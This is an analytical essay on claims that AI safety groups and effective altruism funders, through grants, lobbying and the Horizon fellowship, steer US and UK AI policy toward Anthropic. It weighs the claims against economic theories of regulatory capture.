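# Do AI safety lobbying and effective altruism tilt US and UK AI policy toward cautious developers?

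## The claim, the groups and the developers

Since 2023, critics of AI regulation have argued that safety-focused groups are helping a few large AI companies, intentionally or not. These groups are non-profits, think tanks, campaigns and funders whose main worry about AI is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced systems. Many take money from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Critics now most often name Anthropic, the San Francisco maker of the Claude models. They say the groups have steered American and British policy toward rules that suit a company like Anthropic and burden its competitors.

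### How the critics put it

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the best-known early version of the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He sorted the people calling for AI rules into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", labels from an economic theory about moral campaigners and profiteers who support the same rule. The Baptists sincerely expect AI to cause disaster, while the Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen expected the Bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big banks did when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis.

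He also criticized the Baptists, writing that anyone who draws a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger too. The links on that passage lead to Stanford, the Brookings Institution, the Center for Humane Technology and a grant announcement from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so his criticism extended well beyond effective altruism. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, objected that the Stanford researchers already worked there and had found many benefits in AI as well as dangers.

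A month later, Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, reported that Andreessen had also accused big companies of wanting a "government-protected cartel". A spokesperson for a16z declined to say which companies he meant. OpenAI was an obvious candidate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified to Congress that May and recommended licensing AI systems above a certain level of capability. But, as Fortune (2023) noted, he too said he opposed regulatory capture, in which private interests bend regulation away from the public interest and toward their own.

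JD Vance, the US vice president, made the argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He told world leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents in this space" and paralyse a promising technology (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) reported that he also warned against "massive players" who might use AI to censor people. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech and claimed that "anti-innovation interest groups" had tried to slow or pause AI development at earlier summits, starting with the one the UK hosted in 2023.

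David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI, made the sharpest version of the claim. In an October 2025 post, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he believed was damaging start-ups.

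Over these two years, the supposed beneficiary has narrowed from an unnamed set of big companies to incumbents in general, and then to a single firm, Anthropic. If safety rules help incumbents, Google, Meta and OpenAI should gain along with Anthropic, but if the rules help Anthropic in particular, those three should lose ground to it, or at least carry a heavier burden.

### Anthropic's answer

Sacks was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark (2025) compared advanced AI to "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was both optimistic about its progress and deeply afraid. The essay contains little policy. Clark wanted AI companies to listen more to labour, social and religious groups, and he urged the public to force companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned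 systems (those whose goals diverge from what people want). He did not propose licences or limits on competitors. One passage gives some support to the allegation of a regulatory strategy. Clark expected a crisis of some kind, and he observed that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on transparency and whistleblowers, only because federal lawmakers had made no progress. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, and likened AI transparency to labels on food and medicine.

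A week later, Anthropic's chief executive pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that SB 53 exempts any company with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer to the complaint about small firms, but a weaker one for a competitor just above the threshold. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, which supports his case on who bears the burden but is also some evidence that the company influenced the text.

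The dispute continued in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks answered that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and that models would wait for approval while China pressed ahead. Kahn granted that large firms usually find compliance easier, but he thought the public could still benefit overall. He gave the example of San Francisco, which regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them.

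Everyone in this argument has money or position at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups. In 2025, Axios' *New AI battle* raised the question of hypocrisy in both camps, because Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests, and Anthropic was voicing fear of AI while raising billions to build it. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show what any particular law did.

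### Three steps

The claim has three parts, and each needs its own evidence:

1. **Influence attempted.** Safety-focused groups try to change policy.
2. **Policy changed.** Governments act differently because of those efforts.
3. **Developers gained.** The change leaves cautious developers better off than they would otherwise have been.

Records of grants, meetings and campaign spending can show that a group tried to influence policy, but not that it succeeded, because a lawmaker may already have held the same view or may have been responding to voters, unions or a scandal in the news. For example, Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the White House supported in 2025, and the Senate voted it down 99 to 1. But Amodei noted that many other organisations opposed it too, and with such a wide margin it is hard to believe that one opponent made the difference.

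A change in policy does not show who profited from it. A law on frontier models imposes duties on Anthropic as well as on its competitors, and those duties could cost Anthropic more than anyone else. Anthropic's commercial success does not show that it profited from policy either. Amodei put the company's annualised revenue at $7 billion in October 2025, up from $1 billion nine months earlier, and all of that growth came before SB 53 took effect in 2026.

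A developer could also gain without any capture. If a group campaigned out of conviction and won a law that happened to suit Anthropic, that would satisfy all three parts of the claim. It would not support Sacks's accusation, which also requires that the company itself pursued the advantage.

### Effective altruism, its main funder and the groups

Effective altruism took shape around 2010 among Oxford philosophers and American charity analysts. They asked which charities did the most good per dollar, and often settled on cheap health measures such as malaria nets. Some members later gave priority to preventing catastrophes, because they thought even a small reduction in the chance of a disaster that kills everyone would do a great deal of good. Many of them came to see advanced AI as the most likely cause of such a disaster. Other effective altruists still work on global health or farm animals,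 and many people who fear an AI catastrophe have no connection with the movement.

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics emphasise its grants to policy organisations and the personal ties between people in its circle and people in Anthropic's.

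The groups do quite different work:

- **Policy research.** The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington writes for officials, as do two British bodies, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London.
- **Model testing.** METR in Berkeley and Apollo Research in London examine new AI systems for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, often with the developers' cooperation.
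- **Placing staff.** The Horizon Institute for Public Service funds fellows with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices and federal agencies.
- **Campaigning for legislation.** The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies for AI bills in the United States. ControlAI, in London, presses members of Parliament for binding rules and for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
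- **Campaigning for a halt.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley wants an international agreement to stop frontier development. PauseAI, a protest movement with American and British branches, wants a pause.

These groups disagree about the labs themselves. An evaluator such as METR needs good relations with developers to do its job, and many researchers in this world think it better for a careful company to be at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. The campaigners for a halt think that no company can build such systems safely, Anthropic included. If they got their way, Anthropic would lose its main business, so their campaigns fit badly with a story in which the whole movement works to Anthropic's advantage. (They might still help it indirectly, since a demand to stop everything can make a transparency law look modest.)

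### What counts as lobbying

People who complain about "effective altruist lobbying" usually mean several activities, only some of which legally count as lobbying. In the United States, organisations whose lobbying passes certain thresholds must register and report their lobbying spending. Charities may lobby only as a minor part of their work, which is why some groups set up a separate "action fund". Britain's much narrower statutory register covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients, but not staff who lobby for their own employer.

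A research grant is not lobbying, even if the research ends up in a senator's briefing. Advice from a fellow whom an outside organisation pays to work in a congressional office usually isn't lobbying either, though it may reach the senator sooner. Public campaigns aim at voters and the press. Election spending has its own rules. For instance, a super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Much of what critics object to is agenda-setting, which is influence over which problems policymakers consider worth acting on before anybody drafts a rule. Agenda-setting leaves the least evidence of all these activities, and most of it will not appear in a lobbying register.

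### Who is a cautious developer?

In this claim, a cautious developer is a frontier developer that presents itself as putting safety first and supports binding rules. The definition covers what a company says and supports, not how carefully it behaves.

Anthropic best fits the description of a cautious developer. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, described it as the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before the bill passed; OpenAI said only afterwards that it could "live with" the bill. But which companies seem cautious changes over time. OpenAI looked like a cautious developer in 2023, when Altman was recommending licences. London-based Google DeepMind is another borderline case, because its chief executive has suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

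Anthropic's own conduct complicates the label further. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy defined levels of AI capability, attached required safeguards to each, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the new version dropped the pledge to pause and replaced the all-or-nothing trigger with more flexible responses. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety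 roadmap, risk reports with provision for external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Critics can read the change as proof that Anthropic's caution was always marketing, while its defenders can blame a race in which no company can slow down alone without falling behind. On either reading, Anthropic now has a stronger reason to want a law that binds its competitors, because it has said in effect that it will not hold back by itself. But a company that sincerely feared a race would want the same law. GovAI adds that voluntary frameworks of this sort have served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If so, Anthropic and any other large developer that has published its own framework may find such laws easy to comply with, because they already do much of what the laws require.

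### The complaint from the left

A different set of critics, mostly on the left, also thinks that talk of catastrophe serves the AI industry. When the Future of Life Institute, another safety-focused group, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors objected that the institute was dwelling on a hypothetical future. They argued that companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power, and that regulators should deal with that. In this view, a parliamentary committee that spends its session on rogue superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software, surveillance or copyright, and the firms that sell today's products escape rules that would have cost them money.

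The diversion argument and Sacks's both start from the claim that safety-focused groups try to shape policy, but they differ on the results. Sacks expects too much regulation, with Anthropic gaining at the expense of start-ups and open-source developers. Under the diversion argument, present harms are regulated too little and every large AI company gains, including those that fight safety bills. This argument could hold even if no safety bill ever passed, because the lost time alone would do the damage. A strict law on frontier models that left weaker competitors struggling would support Sacks, while a long debate about catastrophe that crowded out laws on discrimination and privacy, with profits up across the industry, would support Bender and Gebru.

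## Economic theory on safety rules that favour particular firms

Sacks and the critics on the left disagree about who gains from AI safety policy, but both draw on an older debate among economists about why governments regulate. The three most relevant papers are George Stigler's from 1971 and two from 1983, one by Bruce Yandle and the other by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. They explain how a rule can protect the public and still make money for particular firms. This theory can show which rules would help which companies, but not whether anybody lobbied for them for that reason.

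### Stigler: regulation as something an industry buys

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mostly for its benefit. He rejected the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have linked the idea with Stigler ever since.

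Stigler argued that the state can force people to do things, which no company can, and that an industry can use this power in four ways: to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine), or fix prices. He thought most industries would rather have barriers than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. For example, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

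Stigler then asked why voters put up with this. Each such policy costs a voter little, learning about it takes time, and elections come only every few years and cover every issue at once. The industry has far more at stake. A politician who turns down ten large industries gains ten rich opponents, while the public hardly notices the benefit. So the industry gives the political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, fundraising and jobs for party workers, and gets its rule in return. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler took from Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group of producers organises more easily than a mass of consumers.

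Frontier AI fits this description quite well, since a few companies have a lot of money and most voters know little about the details of AI bills. Stigler would expect those companies to seek control over entry, and the licences that Altman recommended in 2023 would give them something close to that.

But Stigler also noted that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest could import only 3.8%. A law that exempts start-ups is therefore compatible with his theory, so the exemption alone is weak evidence against capture.

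Stigler's best evidence came from trucking. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. He found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Concern for the roads can't explain why Texas and Louisiana limited trucks serving two or more railway stations to 7,000-pound loads but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one, which did not compete with the railway.

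His results on occupational licensing were much weaker. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations were licensed earlier, in a sample of 11, including barbers and vets, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. A later assessment in ProMarket concluded that he "overclaims" in his most famous line.

Sam Peltzman, who also developed the theory, takes a softer position. He accepts that a rule may do good on balance and still hurt competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and big drug companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms, which Andreessen treats as a victory for the big banks, aimed to make banks safer but also led many small banks to exit. If Peltzman is right, an AI law that burdens small developers more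 than large ones is not necessarily a bad law.

### Yandle: bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle developed his theory from his work at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, which he joined in 1976 and where he reviewed rules that federal agencies proposed. He recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he expected to teach the regulators some basic economics, but many of them already knew a good deal. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that he would get rid of them.

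Yandle concluded that firms and workers want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and that a carefully written regulation can provide it while citizens think it serves only the public. His "bootleggers and Baptists" theory is named after supporters of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they face no legal competition that day. Regulators are content too, because the rule is easy to administer. Yandle thought such arrangements worked best when the rule addressed a serious worry the public already had, such as alcohol.

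The two groups do not have to coordinate, and the Baptists can be sincere. The theory also does not address whether Sunday drinking is harmful. If it is, the law may be worth having even though bootleggers profit from it.

Yandle expected rules of this kind to last, because the people who fought for them will fight to keep them. The main exceptions come when conditions change. New technology can leave a company stuck with regulations that once protected it. His example was AT&T, whose telephone monopoly lost much of its value when microwave and satellite systems arrived. AI changes much faster than telephones did, so a law that suits Anthropic's current methods might become a nuisance to the company within a few years.

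Yandle later applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He cast Altman as a Baptist for appealing to protect humanity, and as a possible bootlegger for wanting a licensing agency, because OpenAI would have a head start and could help set standards for everybody else. Yandle wrote "who can know?" about whether the appeal was sincere. He counted Microsoft and Google as possible bootleggers too, since both called for regulation soon afterwards. He also worried that "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products alongside regulators, would let competitors see each other's work and could lead to cartel-like behaviour.

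This version is harder to test than the original. In the Sunday-closing story, an observer can tell the Baptists from the bootleggers and ask which group persuaded the legislature. When one person is both, every company that talks about safety and might profit from a rule fits the theory, whatever its motives. Yandle also draws his examples from the whole top tier of the industry and does not mention Anthropic or effective altruism, so his essay supports the general complaint about large incumbents better than Sacks's complaint about one firm.

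R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance of AI, addresses the claim about safety-focused groups more directly. It casts "AI safety advocates" as the Baptists and grants that many are "undoubtedly sincere", but argues that the outcome is the same as if industry had lobbied directly. Its most useful point is that advocates who meet lawmakers repeatedly can shape how lawmakers understand an unfamiliar subject, and companies can then change the resulting bills to suit their own interests. Its conclusion that smaller firms and new entrants will bear the costs is less convincing for a law with an exemption like SB 53's.

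*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later account by another economist with government experience, extended the theory to the deregulation of that period and found the pattern "universal". In AI, a person who sincerely believes that faster progress will cure diseases can campaign for the same repeal as an investor who wants lower costs for the start-ups he owns. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude", and it is too crude to show which of two such coalitions serves the public better.

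### Salop and Scheffman: raising rivals' costs

Stigler and Yandle explain why a firm might want regulation, and Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when it would profit. *Raising Rivals' Costs* argues that making rivals' operations more expensive is often a better strategy than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Higher costs make rivals produce less right away, even if they stay in the market, so the stronger firm can raise its price or take a larger share without losing money first. The paper mentions product standards and other government regulations as ways of doing this, and notes that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

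Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Suppose a new rule raises the dominant firm's average cost per unit by ΔAC, and raises the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, by ΔMC. The small firms cut their output and the market price goes up by Δp. If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, it profits whenever Δp is greater than ΔAC. For small changes, their equations imply that

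Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

Here s is how much more the small firms would supply if the price rose by a dollar, and d is how much less customers would buy. If s and d are equal, the price rises by half of ΔMC. The dominant firm then profits only if the rule raises its rivals' marginal cost by more than twice as much as its own average cost. If customers would buy the same quantity at any price, d is zero and the dominant firm can profit from a much smaller difference between the two cost increases.

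So a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money, and having to comply with the rule itself does not prove its good faith. But the model fits AI disclosure laws rather badly. Writing a safety framework or a risk report costs about the same whether a company answers a million queries or a billion, so it is mostly a fixed cost. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. A purely fixed cost leaves ΔMC at zero, so the price does not move and the dominant firm gains nothing through this channel. It could still gain if the cost drove out a competitor or deterred one from entering, which Salop and Scheffman also allowed for.

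### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a disclosure law applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Complying costs $20 million a year for a developer that starts from nothing and $5 million a year for one that already does most of what the law requires.

| Invented developer | Annual revenue | Annual cost of the law | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
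| Cautious giant | $50 billion | $5 million | 0.01% |
| Ordinary giant | $50 billion | $20 million | 0.04% |
| Mid-sized developer | $600 million | $20 million | 3.3% |
| Start-up | $400 million | nothing | 0% |

The mid-sized developer bears the heaviest burden relative to its revenue. Compliance costs it 3.3% of revenue, more than 80 times the ordinary giant's share, and that could be a large part of its profit or research budget. The start-up pays nothing, but it will owe 4% of its revenue as soon as that revenue reaches $500 million.

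In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warned that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics will cover more and more developers as the technology advances, including small firms that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate frontier companies than individual models.

The cautious giant pays only $15 million less than the ordinary giant, a difference of 0.03% of revenue, and a company of that size would probably not plan a political strategy around it. Even if the mid-sized developer had also done most of the work in advance and paid only $5 million, the law would still cost it 0.8% of revenue, about 20 times the share that the ordinary giant pays after doing none of it in advance. A law can therefore favour large firms without favouring cautious ones much.

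A law could instead require government approval before a release. If the regulator took six weeks to approve a new model that would add 10% to the ordinary giant's revenue, or $5 billion a year, the company would lose $5 billion × 6/52, or about $577 million. That is 38 times the $15 million difference under the disclosure law, which a delay of little more than a day would match.

The $577 million is lost revenue rather than lost profit, and some customers might wait for the model. With one exception, the cautious giant gains only to the extent that the regulator delays it less than its rival. If both wait six weeks, neither moves ahead, and if the cautious giant has the more capable model, it might face the longer review. The exception is when the cautious giant already spends six weeks testing each model before release and the ordinary giant does not. The approval rule then removes the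 ordinary giant's head start, even if the regulator favours neither firm. A critic would call this an advantage for the cautious firm, while a supporter would say the rule had removed a disadvantage of being careful.

Even with these qualifications, approval and delay rules can matter far more than disclosure rules. A charge of regulatory capture is much more plausible against a company that wants a licensing system with a say over its competitors' releases than against one that wants everybody to publish a safety report. (What real laws cost, and where their thresholds lie, is a matter for evidence rather than theory.)

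### What would prove capture

Stigler wanted economists to work backwards, looking at who gains from a policy and inferring its purpose from that. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this habit has led scholars to find capture far too easily. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss want an accusation of capture to do three things:

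1. state what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and toward the special interest;
3. show that the special interest intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They consider it "deeply insufficient" as proof of capture that an industry benefits from a regulation. The same result could come from mistakes, coincidence, or a policy that serves the public and happens to help the industry. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), a chapter in the same book, extends the argument to studies that find agencies or legislatures doing what an industry wants. These findings may reflect ordinary representation, or a case where the public and the industry want the same thing. So if a state passes a transparency law that closely resembles what Anthropic asked for,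 the resemblance does not prove capture.

Carpenter and Moss admit that this demanding standard may miss some real cases. They think the old federal regulation of airlines probably comes closest to meeting it, but even there they see reason to doubt the evidence on the third requirement.

For AI, the first requirement is the hardest to meet. People who think advanced AI could plausibly kill millions will see a strict law as a move toward the public interest, and so not as capture, however much Anthropic earns from it, while people who think the danger is mostly imaginary will see a cost with no benefit. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using statutes as a benchmark, so that capture means bending an agency away from the purpose of those statutes. This would work for a future AI regulator, but it doesn't help much when the dispute is over the statute itself. A review in Democracy Journal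 argues that disagreement about the public interest is normal in a democracy and no reason to give up on the idea. Critics should say which AI policy they think would serve the public, so that others can measure the alleged shift against it.

Interests other than the regulated industry can also capture policy. Carpenter and Moss mention activists who value safety or the environment more than the public does. If safety-focused groups won stricter rules than a well-informed public would want, this would be a kind of capture even if every AI company lost money. Dean Ball described a different scenario in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while California was considering SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models. He imagined a small agency with little to do, in a state where parents had begun to teach their children at home with AI. Teachers' unions and friendly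 legislators would press the agency to investigate the models, and it would agree in order to protect its budget. The winners in this scenario are existing interests outside the AI industry, and Anthropic is among the losers.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They think weak capture is common. So even proof that Anthropic had shaped a law in its own favour would not be enough to justify repealing it.

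Since motives are private, evidence on the third requirement will usually be indirect. These observations would help to separate capture from sincere advocacy:

- **Costs to the supporter.** A company that backs a rule which costs it more than its rivals is hard to explain as a captor. The comparison should allow for size, since a giant can pay more dollars than a small rival and still bear much less per unit of output.
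- **Consistency.** A sincere advocate should want the same rule when its commercial position changes, for example when its own model would be the next one delayed. The same applies to a safety-focused group whose position predates its connection with a company or funder.
- **Disagreement with the beneficiary.** If the groups keep pushing for provisions that Anthropic opposes, they are probably not working on its behalf. If they regularly drop such provisions once it objects, this needs explaining.
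- **Unnecessary detail.** A law that demands one company's particular testing method, when other methods would work as well, looks more like capture than a law that sets a goal and lets developers choose how to meet it.
- **Private records.** Emails or drafts in which a company weighs the harm to its competitors would be the most direct evidence of intent.

None of these is decisive alone. A company acting strategically might accept a costly provision to build trust, and one that sincerely cares about safety might still recommend its own testing method because it knows that method best.

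### When a powerful industry wants weak rules

Under Stigler's argument about money and organisation, powerful companies could use their influence to keep regulation away just as easily as to get more of it than the public needs.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between governments' learning and the AI industry's growing political power. Governments don't yet know which AI rules would be best, and they learn about many harms only when people use the technology. Meanwhile, the industry grows and gains political power, which depends on how many jobs and votes the companies can influence, where those votes are, how much money the companies have, and how sympathetic the public is. By the time a government knows what to do, the industry may be strong enough to stop it. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, which he says became the largest political contributor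 in the 2024 American elections.

The second part of his argument fits the critics' story better. The first companies to succeed commercially are also the first to gain political power, which they can use to lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later competitors then have to copy that approach, and other ways of building AI may go unexplored. The same companies might therefore fight regulation while they are growing and later use it against newcomers.

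Callander suggests giving an agency authority over AI early, before the industry becomes too powerful, though he admits that the industry might capture the agency. In his model, a safety-focused group that wins binding rules early would be a check on the industry, whereas Stigler's followers would expect companies to try to take over the same agency. The disagreement is largely about timing and whether anyone can write a good rule before the harms are clear.

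A weak law can also serve an industry by preventing a stronger one. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission the Act had set up satisfied the public's demand for supervision, even though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter shows what one interested lawyer expected, not what the commission later did. Still, Olney's reasoning could apply to a modest AI transparency law. A frontier developer might support one because it believes in transparency, because its competitors would find compliance harder, or because it hopes to avoid a licensing system. If the law did prevent licensing, all the large developers would gain, including those that had publicly opposed it.

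## Grants, fellowships and lobbying records in Washington

Few people write down their political calculations as plainly as Olney did, so most of what outsiders can check about influence on American AI policy comes from grant announcements, staff biographies and lobbying disclosures. These records are evidence only for the first step of the critics' claim, the attempt to influence policy, but they also give a rough idea of who has access and how much each side spends.

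### The Horizon fellowship

Politico published the best-known investigation of these groups, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, in October 2023. Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for what became the first group of fellows.

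Most Horizon fellows have a background in AI or biotechnology. Horizon trains them for policy work and helps them find a placement. Early placements lasted one or two years, according to a profile in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a non-profit pay the fellow's salary, so a Senate office can get an AI expert without paying one. Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

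Many of the fellows' hosts in 2023 were important to AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for his work on AI, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, or at think tanks such as the RAND Corporation.

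Open Philanthropy said on a web page that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and in educating members of Congress and their colleagues about technology. Their actual duties seem to have varied a lot. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy, and the Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law that subsidises chip manufacturing. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

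Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, thought supervision by the host was not enough. He said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft legislation that might benefit their backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

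Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate legal entity. Both pointed to similar fellowships run by TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

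Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", though it also praised ideological diversity and said candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Later, an effective altruism website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* among its opportunities to work on global catastrophic risks. People who already worry about AI disasters are therefore more likely to hear of the fellowship and apply, even if Horizon never asks what they believe.

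In its summary of Politico's findings, Fortune (2023) said Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong for the fellowship, since Bordelon took many of the placements from Horizon's own website. Horizon and Open Philanthropy were less open about the money. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

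The Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Commerce Department. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. Horizon told the Examiner that host organisations alone decide what fellows work on, and a source close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism. Some had published essays against its apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation of AI.

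The Examiner focused most on export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China and have the support of many effective altruists. Horizon's profiles described one fellow who had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

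This is the closest either investigation comes to connecting a fellow with a particular bill, and the only evidence is that the fellow worked in the office that produced it. Banks had served on the House select committee on China before he entered the Senate, so he hardly needed a fellow to interest him in the subject. The fellow might still have improved the drafting or suggested the mechanism, but so might a competent aide with no link to effective altruism. The bill would also have helped every American company that buys these chips, not only Anthropic.

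The fellowship's effect could grow over time through the careers it starts. Both fellows who worked on export controls received offers to stay in government. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, in which the charity evaluator Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, claims that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. A funder that pays for one year of a fellow's work may therefore help to put that person in government for a decade, though it has no control over them after the first year.

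### Money for think tanks

Politico reported much larger grants to research organisations, along with an early one to OpenAI:

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy grant | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million | before its launch in 2019 |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| Horizon | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
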